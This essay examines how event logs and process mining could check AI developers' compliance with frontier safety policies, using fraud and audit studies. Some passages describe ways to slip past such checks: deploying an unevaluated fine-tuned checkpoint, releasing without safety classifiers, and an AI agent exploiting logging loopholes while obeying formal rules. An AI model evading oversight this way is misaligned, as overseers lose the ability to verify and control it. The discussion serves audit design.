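OpenAI has already had to apply a threshold of this kind. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in its upcoming model Astra, given the model's strong results on internal evaluations and expert assessments. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On September 1, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Anyone checking whether the safeguards were in place on time would have to decide which of these conclusions triggered the requirement, which can't be determined from the log.

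### Three clauses translated

The timing of Risk Reports is easy to translate. Anthropic will publish one every three to six months, and each will cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If pᵢ is the publication date of report number i and cᵢ is the date it covers, the rule is

pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ ≤ 6 months, and 0 ≤ pᵢ − cᵢ ≤ 30 days

The check needs only the publication events, with the coverage date as an attribute, so anyone with a web browser could do it. The rule leaves out the three-month figure because it is presumably not meant to forbid an early report. The check doesn't test whether the report is accurate or includes every model it should. Testing for missing models would require an inventory of the models in use inside the company.

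A commitment about internal models is only partly checkable. Anthropic may find that a model it uses internally could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, significantly greater than those of any model it has publicly analysed. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days "of determining" this. For each model m the rule is

G(determined(m) → F≤30 days published(m))

G again means "at every point in the trace", and F means "at this point or some later one", here within 30 days. The log must record the determination and the publication as events, both linked to the same model.

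The determination is the weak point because the company decides when to make it. Suppose staff start using a model on March 1, the company makes its determination on May 30, and it publishes on June 20. It has met the deadline with nine days to spare, although the model has been in use for 111 days. If it never makes a determination, the deadline never applies. Logging the date of internal deployment would at least reveal the delay. A stricter rule could require a recorded yes or no for every internal model within, say, two weeks of first use, but Anthropic has not promised that.

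Some clauses can't be translated at all. Anthropic describes its protective measures in its Risk Reports and may later change them. When a change is lasting, the company "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that it does not significantly increase the level of risk. Written as a rule, this would be

G(lasting change(x) → strong attempt(x))

No computer system records whether an attempt was strong, and there is no agreed measure of the level of risk. An auditor could substitute a rule that someone must file a risk assessment before each change, G(change(x) → O assessment(x)). A program can check this rule, but the rule is a different commitment, because a one-line assessment would satisfy it and an engineer who thought hard about the change but wrote nothing down would violate it.

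### From policy wording to controls

Somebody has to decide on such substitutions before a program can check anything. Homewood and colleagues describe three options for reviewers. Reviewers can use the safety framework as it stands. They can translate it into a control framework, which is a list of specific measures, and check whether the company has implemented each one. Or they can translate it into a process framework and check whether each of the company's processes has reached a target level of maturity.

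Controls are easier to check against logs than maturity ratings are. For OpenAI's "High" threshold, one control might be that the release service refuses any model without a recorded capability level, and another that it records which safeguards were running at launch. A program can search the logs for exceptions to either. Logs could also contribute to a maturity rating, for example by showing that evaluations reliably start a month before release, or that half of them start the day before. Homewood and colleagues recommend a light-touch control framework for a "more ambitious" review and a fuller one for a "comprehensive" review. Their "minimalist" review uses the policy as written, which would leave little that a program could check in the logs.

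They also warn that some commitments are so vague that a wide range of behaviour would satisfy them, which could turn reviews into a box-ticking exercise. Optional clauses are worse, because nothing recorded in a log could violate them. Their example is an earlier Anthropic policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. They suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that state what would trigger a consultation. These commitments are close to rules in temporal logic.

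The current policies still contain optional wording. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties" on a Risk Report. One report without outside feedback would not break that promise, but a long run of them could. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a web page that summarises the company's policy, promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", and the company would presumably decide what is appropriate.

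Interpreting a rule also gives power to whoever does it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on what the policy means and also approves deployment decisions, so a question about a rule may go to the person whose decision it constrains. Writing down and dating the controls before a release would make it harder to choose a convenient reading afterwards. This matters for the outside review that Anthropic has promised to commission roughly once a year. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" and cover the policy's "main procedural commitments", but the policy does not list them. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers should point out any commitment that was too unclear to assess, so that the company can fix the wording.

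### Why a model is an awkward case to follow

Even a precise rule needs a case to apply to. The invented log treats each model version as one case with one history, like an insurance claim, but real models don't always fit this pattern. Engineers may fine-tune one checkpoint (train it further on narrower data) separately for a chat product and a coding product, and may later merge the results by averaging the weights. They may also keep fine-tuning after the safety team has finished its tests. One evaluation can cover several versions, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports.

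An ordinary event log assigns each event to exactly one case, so it doesn't handle evaluations that cover several model versions well. If each version is a case, an evaluation of three versions has to be copied into three traces, which inflates the count of evaluations. Process-mining researchers call this convergence. If the whole model family is one case, the evaluation of one version and the release of another appear in the same trace, as steps in a single history. This is called divergence, and it is the more dangerous error for a release gate because it can hide a missing evaluation.

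Object-centric event logs avoid both problems by letting an event refer to several things at once. In place of a single case identifier, each event has a set of objects:

e = (a, t, O, d₁, …, dₘ)

Here O is the set of linked objects, and the other symbols mean the same as in an ordinary event log. The objects can be of different types, such as checkpoints, reports and releases. Suppose a developer's systems hold these records for a third invented release, M-43, and two checkpoints, K1 and K2:

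| Date | Activity | Linked objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2026-08-03 | Register training run (T) | M-43 |
| 2026-09-14 | Run evaluation (E) | M-43, K1 |
| 2026-09-16 | Fine-tune | K1 (input), K2 (output) |
| 2026-09-18 | File safety report (S) | M-43, K1 |
| 2026-09-21 | Obtain approval (A) | M-43, K1 |
| 2026-09-22 | Deploy (D) | M-43, K2 |

Anyone who follows only M-43 gets the trace ⟨T, E, S, A, D⟩, which matches the procedure perfectly. The training system recorded the fine-tuning under the checkpoints' names and not the release's, so it doesn't appear. The picture changes when the analyst follows the checkpoints. K2 has only two events, the fine-tuning that produced it and its deployment. The rule that catches this is

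for every checkpoint k: G(deploy(k) → O evaluate(k))

K2 breaks it. The developer evaluated, reported on and approved K1, and then released something else.

Comparing the checkpoint identifiers at E and D would also have revealed the mismatch. The object-centric log also shows that K2 was fine-tuned from K1 two days after the test. This matters because a small amount of further training may be harmless, and a policy can allow for it. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic had to repeat its comprehensive assessment only after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. K2 would pass a rule with that kind of tolerance if it had an evaluated ancestor and the training in between stayed under the limit. To check this, the log would have to record how much computing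 power each fine-tuning step used.

Merged checkpoints are harder to write a rule for. Suppose the developer averages K2 with another checkpoint, K3, after evaluating both. The merged model has two evaluated parents and almost no training since, but nobody has tested the combination. The rule's author must decide whether a merge always needs a new evaluation. The developer should also link each deployment event to the configuration that was running, because a model's safeguards can include separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. Otherwise, a developer could evaluate a model with its classifiers on and release the same weights with them off, without breaking the checkpoint rule.

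### Policies that change, and authorised exceptions

Training a model can take longer than one version of a safety policy stays in force. Anthropic's policy went through five versions, 3.0 to 3.4, in the 134 days between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A model that started training in March and was released in mid-July would have been developed under all five.

Some of the changes affect what counts as a violation. Until July 8, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since then it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. If 300 employees had clearance and the company gave 250 of them access to a report, the access log would show a violation under the old version but compliance under the new one. The natural solution is to store each rule with its version number and effective date, and to judge each event by the version in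 force that day. If a rule links two events and the policy changes between them, the company also has to decide which version applies. It should decide this when it changes the policy, not when it checks the log.

The February rewrite had larger consequences. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that the company had originally committed to an ordering rule, under which it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic still committed to delay in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. If logs showed development continuing without the protections, that could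 have violated the policy in January but complied with it in March.

A company could also loosen a rule just before a release that would have broken it. A late change may have good reasons, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August while deciding how dangerous Astra was. A checker should therefore treat policy changes as events in the log and list any rule that changed while a model was in development. Anthropic has made this fairly easy. It promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the effective date and to record the differences in a changelog, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on policy changes since the previous report. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a process for updating and approving that framework.

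Exceptions need similar treatment. Some are part of the normal system: Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from its classifiers, so a log entry showing a user without them may be entirely proper. The company also allows itself to depart from the protections described in a Risk Report, as long as it tracks noteworthy deviations and reports them, generally in a later Risk Report. In temporal logic this is a rule about what must follow a deviation:

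G(noteworthy deviation(x) → F reported(x))

Someone still has to decide which deviations are noteworthy. A stricter developer could require permission in advance. The log would then need to record who granted each exception, what it covered and when it expired, and a skipped step would pass the check only if a valid exception already existed. The number of exceptions also matters, because a developer that skips the evaluation for 40 of its 50 releases, each time with permission, still complies with its policy on all 50.

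### Meeting the rule and missing its purpose

A developer can satisfy every rule and still learn nothing about its model. It can run a weak evaluation on time, file a report with little detail and approve it the next morning, and the logs will show no violations. Strict checking might make this worse by giving staff a reason to care more about meeting the deadline than about running a good test.

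Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round three days late but had used the extra time to improve the tests. A conformance check would have marked that round as a violation even though the delay made the evaluation better. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months because the company had found that the shorter one pushed teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness.

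The improvement was in elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. One basic technique is to give the model many attempts at a task and count the best. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in N attempts is

1 − 0.95ᴺ

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 40 per cent in ten attempts and about 92 per cent in fifty. An evaluator who tries once will probably report that the model can't do the task, while a determined criminal could keep trying. An ordinary log records a single event whether there was one attempt or fifty.

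A more detailed log would distinguish token evaluations from serious ones. The evaluation service could record the number of attempts at each task, the computing power used, the tools the model could use (such as web search or a code interpreter), and whether the model could reason in writing before it answered. An auditor could then check that the evaluation met a minimum level of effort, and would notice if the number of attempts fell suddenly before an important release. These records would take little extra work to keep because the testing software already has the information.

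It doesn't answer the whole objection, because a developer can put in a lot of effort and still not do enough. Fifty attempts with a badly worded prompt may reveal less than five with a good one. If the policy sets a minimum, staff may also treat it as the target. Anthropic's early policy contained figures of this kind, such as using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. I think the change was reasonable for safety, but it made the requirement much harder to check.

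The same difficulty appears when a company sets itself a goal with a date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its classifiers that did at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. The date is easy to verify, but success depended on a judgment in a report about whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders', and a reader would have to examine the findings to check that judgment.

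A developer could keep the general standard in its policy and, before each evaluation starts, file a plan that specifies the number of attempts, the tools and the computing power for that model. A program could then compare the plan with the evaluation service's log and detect, for example, that the team planned fifty attempts but ran five. Someone who understands the task and the people who might misuse the model would still have to judge whether fifty attempts were enough.

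## Controlled tests of how well deviations are detected

In ordinary use, nobody can count the violations a check misses, because nobody has a full list of them. Researchers therefore plant violations by altering some of the cases in a log, then run the check and count how many altered cases it flags and how many unaltered cases it flags by mistake. Nobody appears to have done this with an AI developer's release records, so the evidence comes from purchasing, parcel deliveries and simulated procedures.

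### Staged purchasing fraud

Baader and Krcmar (2018), in *Reducing false positives in fraud detection*, searched for fraud in purchasing records, which run from placing an order to paying the supplier. They combined "red flags" (hints of unusual behaviour) with process mining, which reconstructed the path of each purchase. They found 15 of 31 frauds (48 per cent), with a false alarm rate of 0.37 per cent.

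The frauds were more realistic than random changes to a log. *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection* (Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues, 2022) reports that they came from a "white-collar hacking contest", a game that teaches players to abuse a company's business software and to detect such abuse. But the researchers added the frauds to an existing database, so the fraudulent entries may differ from the normal ones in ways that have nothing to do with fraud, which could make them easier to find.

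Tritscher and colleagues built a data set without this weakness. Teams of five ran a simulated manufacturer in real SAP business software, and in some rounds one player followed an auditing expert's instructions to commit fraud, at most twice per simulated month. In one of the data set's twelve types of fraud, a buyer and a supervisor collude to order goods the company doesn't need. The purchase has the two signatures that many companies require, so a separation-of-duties rule would not flag it. Such a rule would also miss a model release approved by two colluding managers.

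The software's own controls blocked one of the attempted thefts. They also ruled out several frauds that earlier researchers had simulated, such as paying twice. A test at an AI developer could have the same flaw if it planted violations that the release system would have blocked.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

Many planted-deviation tests evaluate anomaly detectors, which need no prescribed procedure because they learn from the log what usually happens and flag what doesn't fit. Nolle, Luettgen and colleagues (2019) compared their neural network, BINet, with eight other methods on 44 logs, 29 synthetic and 15 from real organisations. BINet predicts each next event and flags events it had rated unlikely. For the test, the researchers altered 30 per cent of the cases by skipping, inserting, repeating or moving steps, or by changing an attribute such as the user.

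The counts they published for the synthetic logs imply these rates for changes to the sequence of steps:

| Planted change | Share of affected events flagged |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar step inserted | 98% |
| Step skipped | about 90% |
| Step moved earlier | 65% |
| Step repeated | 45% |
| Step moved later | 40% |

BINet wrongly flagged about 0.35 per cent of normal events. It could detect a moved step either at its new position or by the gap it left behind, and it flagged 57 per cent of those gaps. Nolle and colleagues attributed many of the misses to the network relying on the latest event and losing information about earlier ones.

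The low figure for late steps matters less for a release gate, where late approvals are one of the main things to catch, because an auditor who knows the rule can check for them without a detector. Checking the log against the rule "no deployment before approval" catches every late approval that the log records correctly. An anomaly detector is more useful for deviations that nobody thought to forbid, but even then it can learn to treat a common violation as normal. One older method in the comparison flagged nothing because it set its threshold from the log it was checking, but it was among the best methods when given a different threshold.

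Scores were lower on real logs. Nolle and colleagues use F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of planted deviations found with the share of flags that were right. For whole cases, the best version of BINet averaged between 0.74 and 0.78 on the groups of synthetic logs, and between 0.37 and 0.62 on the real ones. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because the real logs probably contained genuine anomalies that nobody had labelled, and the test counts a correct flag on one of those as a false alarm.

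### How many flags are real

Altering 30 per cent of the cases also makes a detector look better than it would in an audit. Other tests also used high rates. *Online anomaly detection using statistical leverage for streaming business process events* (2021) altered 10 per cent of traces, and *Analyzing Business Process Anomalies Using Autoencoders* (2018) used 600 artificial logs in which between 10 and 100 per cent of traces were anomalous. A developer that takes its safety framework at all seriously should break it far less often.

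Suppose a log has 1,000 cases, 5 of which are true violations. A detector finds 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other cases. The expected numbers are

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 real flags, and 0.02 × 995 = 19.9 false ones

An auditor gets about 24 flags, of which 4 or 5 are real. In general, if v is the share of cases that are violations, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

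vd / (vd + (1 − v)f)

The table compares this detector's performance on two logs. It also includes a detector with the rates that Baader and Krcmar reported, assuming those rates would apply here.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Violations per 1,000 cases | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 300 | 270 | 14 | 95% |
| 90% | 2% | 5 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
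| 48% | 0.37% | 5 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 40% |

The third detector wastes less of the auditor's time but misses more than half of the violations. The second is the better choice for model releases, because an auditor can investigate 24 flags in a few days, while a missed violation could leave a dangerous model in public use. At a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a developer with 50 releases a year would get only about one false alarm. In a log of a million training jobs, the same rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms, too many to investigate.

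### Errors in the log itself

Even a correctly written rule can raise false alarms if the log is incomplete. Suppose the 5 violations are releases that nobody approved, and the approval system fails to record 1 per cent of approvals. About 10 of the 995 approved releases will then look unapproved, twice the number of real violations.

Event logs can have faults other than missing events. *A Multi-View Framework to Detect Redundant Activity Labels* (2021) cites a list of 11 common imperfections in event logs, including wrong timestamps and redundant labels. If one team logs "approve" and another logs "sign-off", a rule that requires "approve" will flag every release by the second team.

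The usual remedies for flawed log data can make an audit less reliable. Pegoraro and colleagues note that analysts most commonly deal with missing or incorrect data by removing the affected traces, provided there are few of them. This is reasonable when the goal is to map an ordinary process, but in a safety audit it would remove releases with no recorded approval, which are what the auditor is looking for. According to *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020), two common ways of handling timestamps that are too imprecise to show which event came first introduce "a severe bias".

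Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen (2025), in *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques*, planted recording errors and real deviations separately, so they knew which was which. They simulated twelve small logs of parcel deliveries, each with two parcels and one planted problem. Six problems were things people did, such as skipping a step, and six were faults in the recording. They then tried three versions of trace alignment:

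- Aligning each parcel, courier or van separately revealed three of the six behavioural deviations. It missed a parcel jumping the queue, a van leaving before it was full, and a courier switching between deliveries.
- Aligning everything together revealed all six, but didn't show who or what was responsible.
- A relaxed version of the joint alignment also revealed all six and often separated the responsible objects from those merely affected, though it sometimes gave the wrong explanation.

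All three methods detected five of the six recording errors. They missed the sixth, a set of timestamps too coarse to show the order of two events, because nothing in the log contradicted the procedure. In another log, the system had recorded a home delivery as a depot delivery. All three methods attributed the mismatch to the courier's doorbell ring, which had really happened.

The test is too small to give a reliable detection rate, and it gives no false alarm rate because every log contained a problem. It does support tracking checkpoints and releases together, as in the invented example of M-43.

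### Language models as rule writers

Language models could do much of the work of turning a written policy into rules. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that earlier systems for extracting rules from policy text, some of them built on language models, were 75 to 85 per cent accurate on isolated tasks. At 80 per cent accuracy, an average of four rules would be wrong in a policy with 20. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 20 right would be about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰).

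So a person has to check the rules. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that people without training in formal methods can't easily tell whether a valid formula matches the meaning of the original requirement. The researchers ask the model to explain each part of its formula in ordinary language, and discuss drawing the formula as a timeline. But the same model wrote the formula, so its explanation may repeat a misreading. Running the rule on a few invented violations is a more independent test.

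The method in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) limits the errors the language model can make. The model has to choose from a fixed list of rule templates and output a clarifying question when the text is ambiguous. A program then rejects any rule with an unknown template or activity. It would not reject a rule that has the right template and activities but puts the activities in the wrong order, such as "no approval before deployment" instead of "no deployment before approval".

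The program also shows an expert how often the log satisfies each rule, and the expert decides which rules to keep. This helps to describe a process accurately, but in an audit it could hide deviations. If a developer skipped approval in 40 of 100 releases, the approval rule would hold in only 60 per cent, and an expert might discard it as a mistranslation of the policy. An auditor should therefore settle the rules before looking at the log.

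### Language models as analysts

A language model could also read the log and judge it directly. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 290,000 traces. In roughly half, the researchers swapped two steps so that, for example, an application was approved before it was reviewed. The models received each trace and a list of activities but no procedure. With six worked examples in the prompt, the better of two small open models reached an F1 of 0.51, against 0.50 for random guessing. Fine-tuning raised both models to 0.79.

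These models have 7 and 8 billion parameters and are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models can do. The answer key also has faults. For example, one of the process diagrams behind the data allowed staff to accept a payment before verifying the payment information.

Larger models can also make mistakes when they must track the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested language models that judged a whole record against a system in which a model labels what happened at each point and a temporal-logic program checks the order. Even with small models as labellers, the system matched or beat frontier models acting as judges. In separate controlled experiments, language models became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. Both difficulties arise in release records, where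 weeks can pass between an evaluation and a deployment, and a framework may contain dozens of rules.

The experiments concerned the behaviour of AI systems, not company procedures. But the same method, in which a model labels text and logical rules are applied to the labels, would suit a developer whose approvals are scattered across emails and tickets. Someone would still need to spot-check the labels, because if the model labels "looks good, but wait for the final report" as an approval, a premature release will pass the logical check.

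Models also make mistakes about the procedure itself. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization* (2025), four models looked for errors in a diagram of a mortgage process. OpenAI's o3 found all the syntax errors, but Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, and they reported errors that weren't there. The test used a single diagram, and newer models have replaced all four.

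*PMAx* (Antonov, Kourani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the language model receives the log's column names, data types and some sample values, but not the full log. The model writes code that runs on the user's own computer, and a second model turns the results into a report. This should prevent invented figures in the calculations, and a developer might like it because its records would stay in-house.

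The researchers demonstrated PMAx but did not measure its accuracy. They used GPT-5.4 to answer five questions about a log of loan applications, checked the code by hand and found it correct. None of the questions was about rule violations, and five answers on one log are too few to estimate an error rate. PMAx's two built-in conformance functions return overall scores, not a list of the cases that broke a rule.

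### Opponents and irregular work

Planted deviations show whether a method can find the types of deviation that the researchers chose, but not how well it would detect deviations by someone who knows the check and wants to get past it. A program that swaps two steps at random does nothing to hide the change, whereas an employee who knows that auditors look for an approval before every deployment can enter one.

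In *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, a research agenda from September 2026, Yang, Wu and colleagues identify several assumptions that ordinary improvements to process mining would not address. They warn against treating logs as neutral measurements, since workarounds, incentives and strategic behaviour all shape what logs record. An AI agent could obey a formal rule while exploiting a loophole in the logging system. People also adapt once a system starts acting on its findings, so a detector that did well on last year's log may do worse on next year's. Yang and colleagues call for benchmarks that include adversarial logs and retest systems after people have reacted to them. This is only a proposal so far, but a developer could run a small version now by asking a few employees who know all the rules to try to get an unevaluated checkpoint through a mock release.

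Research at an AI company is also less regular than the procedures in these tests. Half of the processes Rebmann and colleagues used had four or fewer distinct activities. AI researchers abandon runs, repeat evaluations and merge checkpoints for good reasons, so a detector has little stable behaviour to learn from. The nearest equivalent among the logs Nolle and colleagues used may be a set of five real logs with 800 to 1,400 cases each but more than 400 distinct activities. No method scored above 0.38 on this set. Unlabelled anomalies may partly explain the low scores. The number of activities can't fully explain them, because BINet scored 0.74 on synthetic logs with more than 150 activities.

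A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by prescribing and recording only a few steps, such as the final evaluation, the approval and the deployment, instead of modeling its research. Researchers could then work in any order before those steps.

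## Field studies in financial auditing

Auditors and researchers have also run process mining on companies' real records, where nobody planted the violations. Most of this work concerns purchasing, in which an employee creates an order, a colleague signs it, someone else releases it to the supplier, the goods and the invoice arrive, and the company pays. As with a model release, the approvals must come before a step that is hard to undo.

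### Purchases that auditors had already examined

Two of the studies used process mining after a company's own auditors had done their checks. *Does Process Mining Add to Internal Auditing?* (Jans, Depaire and Vanhoof, 2011) analysed purchasing at a large multinational financial institution and identified more problems with its financial controls than the traditional audit had. It found payments that nobody had approved, breaches of separation of duties, and violations of the company's own procedures. *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2012) found control failures that internal auditors at a major European financial services provider had missed when they checked the same purchasing data.

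These results are encouraging, but a fair comparison would also include anything that the ordinary audit caught and process mining missed. Both papers may also cover the same company, since they share a lead author and describe similar firms.

A log can reveal more than a traditional audit, partly because traditional audits rely mainly on what employees typed in. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, gives the example of an invoice for $120, dated February 10 and properly signed. The log shows that Mike entered it on February 12 with a value of $100. John changed the value to $120 at 8:43 that morning and signed the invoice at 8:44. The change may have an innocent explanation, but an auditor who saw only the finished invoice wouldn't know to ask about it.

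The accounting software records these details automatically, whatever the employee types. The paper sets aside the possibility of employees altering the log, on the grounds that any kind of audit would then be vulnerable. This simplification is reasonable for purchasing clerks, who seldom administer the accounting system. At an AI developer, however, the engineers under review may also run the systems that record their work.

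A log also covers the whole year. If an auditor tests on one day whether the software blocks unapproved orders, the result holds only for that day, because staff can change the settings. The year's records show whether any unapproved order got through. The same check would work on an AI developer's release gate.

### What the flagged cases turned out to be

One case study, *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, reports in some detail what people found when they looked into the suspicious cases. This paper by Jans, Lybaert and colleagues is an early version of *A business process mining application for internal transaction fraud mitigation* (2011). The company, called Epsilon in the paper, ranked among the top 20 European financial institutions. The researchers chose to study purchasing because Epsilon's compliance department had no fraud files on that part of the business,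 although it was presumably as vulnerable as any other.

The data covered Belgian purchases that led to an invoice in 2007. Each of the 402,108 cases was one line of a purchase order. The researchers took a random sample of 10,000 cases to keep the computation manageable. The sample contained 62,531 events by 290 people. Although the procedure had only seven kinds of step, the cases followed 161 different paths. The seven most common paths covered 90 per cent of cases, and an expert on Epsilon's procedures confirmed that all seven were allowed.

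Some of the rarer paths looked like violations. In three cases, the log showed goods arriving directly after a signature, with no release in between, but all three had been released earlier. Staff sign and release whole orders, while the log tracked each order line separately, so the trace probably included a second signature meant for another line. The same difficulty arises when an evaluation covers several model versions.

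In another 55 cases, payment came directly after the release, with no invoice in between. The early version of the study left these for a later check. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining* appears to use the same sample, since its most common path also occurs in 3,066 of 10,000 cases. It reports that every payment followed an invoice with the same reference number, which would clear all 55 cases of payment without an invoice.

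The researchers also noticed that one employee had signed 1,512 times and released 1,733 times. This would break the separation of duties only if the employee had done both for the same purchase, and the later check showed that no employee had done this.

One check did find a real problem. In 21 cases, the person who released the order also recorded that the goods had arrived. Someone in that position could order goods that don't exist and then confirm their delivery. Epsilon had a rule against one person doing both steps but had not set up its software to enforce it.

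| Check on 10,000 order lines | Cases flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goods received directly after a signature | 3 | All had an earlier release |
| Payment directly after release | 55 | All apparently had a matching invoice |
| Same person signed and released | 0 | No breach |
| Same person released the order and recorded the goods | 21 | Control not enforced |

Of the 79 flagged cases, 21 (27 per cent) were real breaches, and all 21 involved the same rule. A breach of this kind creates an opportunity for fraud but doesn't show that anyone committed it. If the sample was typical, about 840 of the 402,108 cases were breaches of this kind.

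The researchers reached these verdicts with the help of experts who knew the purchasing process. They needed this help because an outsider wouldn't know that staff release whole orders at once. A reviewer at an AI developer would also depend on the developer's staff, who might be too ready to offer an innocent explanation. The Epsilon researchers checked such explanations by going back to the records of the three suspicious deliveries to look for the releases.

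Fraud is also possible on the paths that the expert approved. In two of the seven, covering 11 per cent of the sample, someone changed the order after its release. Many such changes are harmless, such as a new delivery address. But Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi describe how an employee could work with a supplier to raise the price slightly after the last approval, staying within the margin that the company tolerates, and take a share of the extra money. To catch this, an auditor has to look at the size of the changes and who keeps making them. An AI developer that allows a little fine-tuning after approval would likewise need to watch for repeated small changes.

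### Exceptions, anomalies and too many flags

Jans and Eulerich (2022), in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing*, call a flagged deviation an exception if the auditor judges that it poses no risk, and an anomaly if the auditor judges that it does. In their invented example, a purchase that got its second approval twice is an exception, and one that went straight from order to payment is an anomaly. A purchase with no record of delivery could be either. The auditor might guess that these purchases were for services, which involve no physical delivery, and test that guess against the data. The auditor then analyses any unexplained cases again.

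In practice, they write, there are too many deviations to inspect them all, so auditors inspect only a sample. A method meant to replace sampling can therefore end with auditors sampling the purchases it flags. This is still better than sampling all purchases, because violations should be much more common among the flagged ones, but some real violations will go unexamined.

An auditor who can't inspect every flag has to decide which ones matter most. In *Auditors’ Risk Perception of Process Control Deficiencies*, Laghmouch, Lizin and colleagues (2024) asked 58 auditors to make such choices. The auditors considered deviations riskiest when a step was missing or when the problem affected a step that reduces the company's assets. Which step was affected accounted for 75 per cent of the perceived risk, and internal and external auditors largely agreed. The experiment measured opinions, and the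 auditors could all be wrong in the same way. Still, auditors of purchasing share a rough sense of what is serious, which reviewers of AI developers have had much less time to form.

In *Auditors' Categorization of Process Deviations*, Hosseinpour and Jans found that experienced auditors sorted 62 deviations into missing, reordered and duplicated steps. The invented model releases described earlier included one of each: a skipped approval, a late approval and a repeated evaluation. Auditors who consider missing steps the riskiest would presumably rank the skipped approval as worse than the late one. Token-based replay also ranks them this way, but ordinary trace alignment does not.

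Sometimes a flagged case reflects a gap in the records. *Case Study* (2023), published on the blog of Fluxicon, which sells process-mining software, gives the account of auditors who examined the City of Vienna's purchases from 2019. In about 7 per cent of cases, the invoice came before the order, and the auditors concluded that some employees were buying things without authorisation. Another 1.4 per cent had an order and nothing after it. These looked like cancelled orders that nobody had marked as cancelled.

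### How widely auditors use it

There doesn't appear to be a published survey of how many audit firms use process mining. Jans and Eulerich wrote in 2022 that internal auditors had adopted it more readily than external auditors, because internal auditors can build it into the company's daily work. External auditors had mostly automated their old checklists and added to them. Jans and Eulerich attribute this partly to unchanged audit standards, and also mention poor data, a lack of training and the cost for smaller firms.

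Other studies have applied the method more broadly. *Process Mining of Event Logs* (Chiu and Jans) checked every case in a real log for unusual paths, breaches of separation of duties and employees involved in several possible violations. *A Case Study on the Application of Process Mining* (Stephan, Lahann and Fettke, 2021) applied process mining to audits of financial statements, using data from a German audit firm. It combined process mining with journal entry tests, which search a company's ledger for suspicious bookings, and found anomalies that traditional analysis could not trace.

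These studies provide limited support for general claims, because Mieke Jans, a Belgian accounting researcher, is an author of nearly all the academic studies in this section, and companies that volunteer their records may have better controls than those that refuse. The studies show that log analysis can find real control failures, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many failures it misses.

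### Checking every record or taking a sample

Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2013), in *The case for process mining in auditing*, list as its first advantage that it analyses all the data and not just a sample. How much this helps depends on how rare the violations are. If a share v of cases are in violation, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of cases are violations, a sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one violation. An auditor needs a sample of 59 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The table also gives the rates from Vienna and Epsilon.

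| Share of cases in violation | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Vienna, invoice before order) | 77% | 42 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.21% (Epsilon, release and goods receipt) | 4% | 1,426 |

A small sample would probably have revealed Vienna's problem, though not every unauthorised purchase. But at Epsilon's rate, an auditor who pulled 20 files would miss the problem 96 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why process mining found things that internal auditors had overlooked.

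An AI developer may have only a few major releases a year, so an auditor has little reason to check a sample rather than all of them. If one of ten releases broke the rules, an auditor who picked five at random would have a 50 per cent chance of including it, and would have to check all ten to raise that chance to at least 95 per cent.

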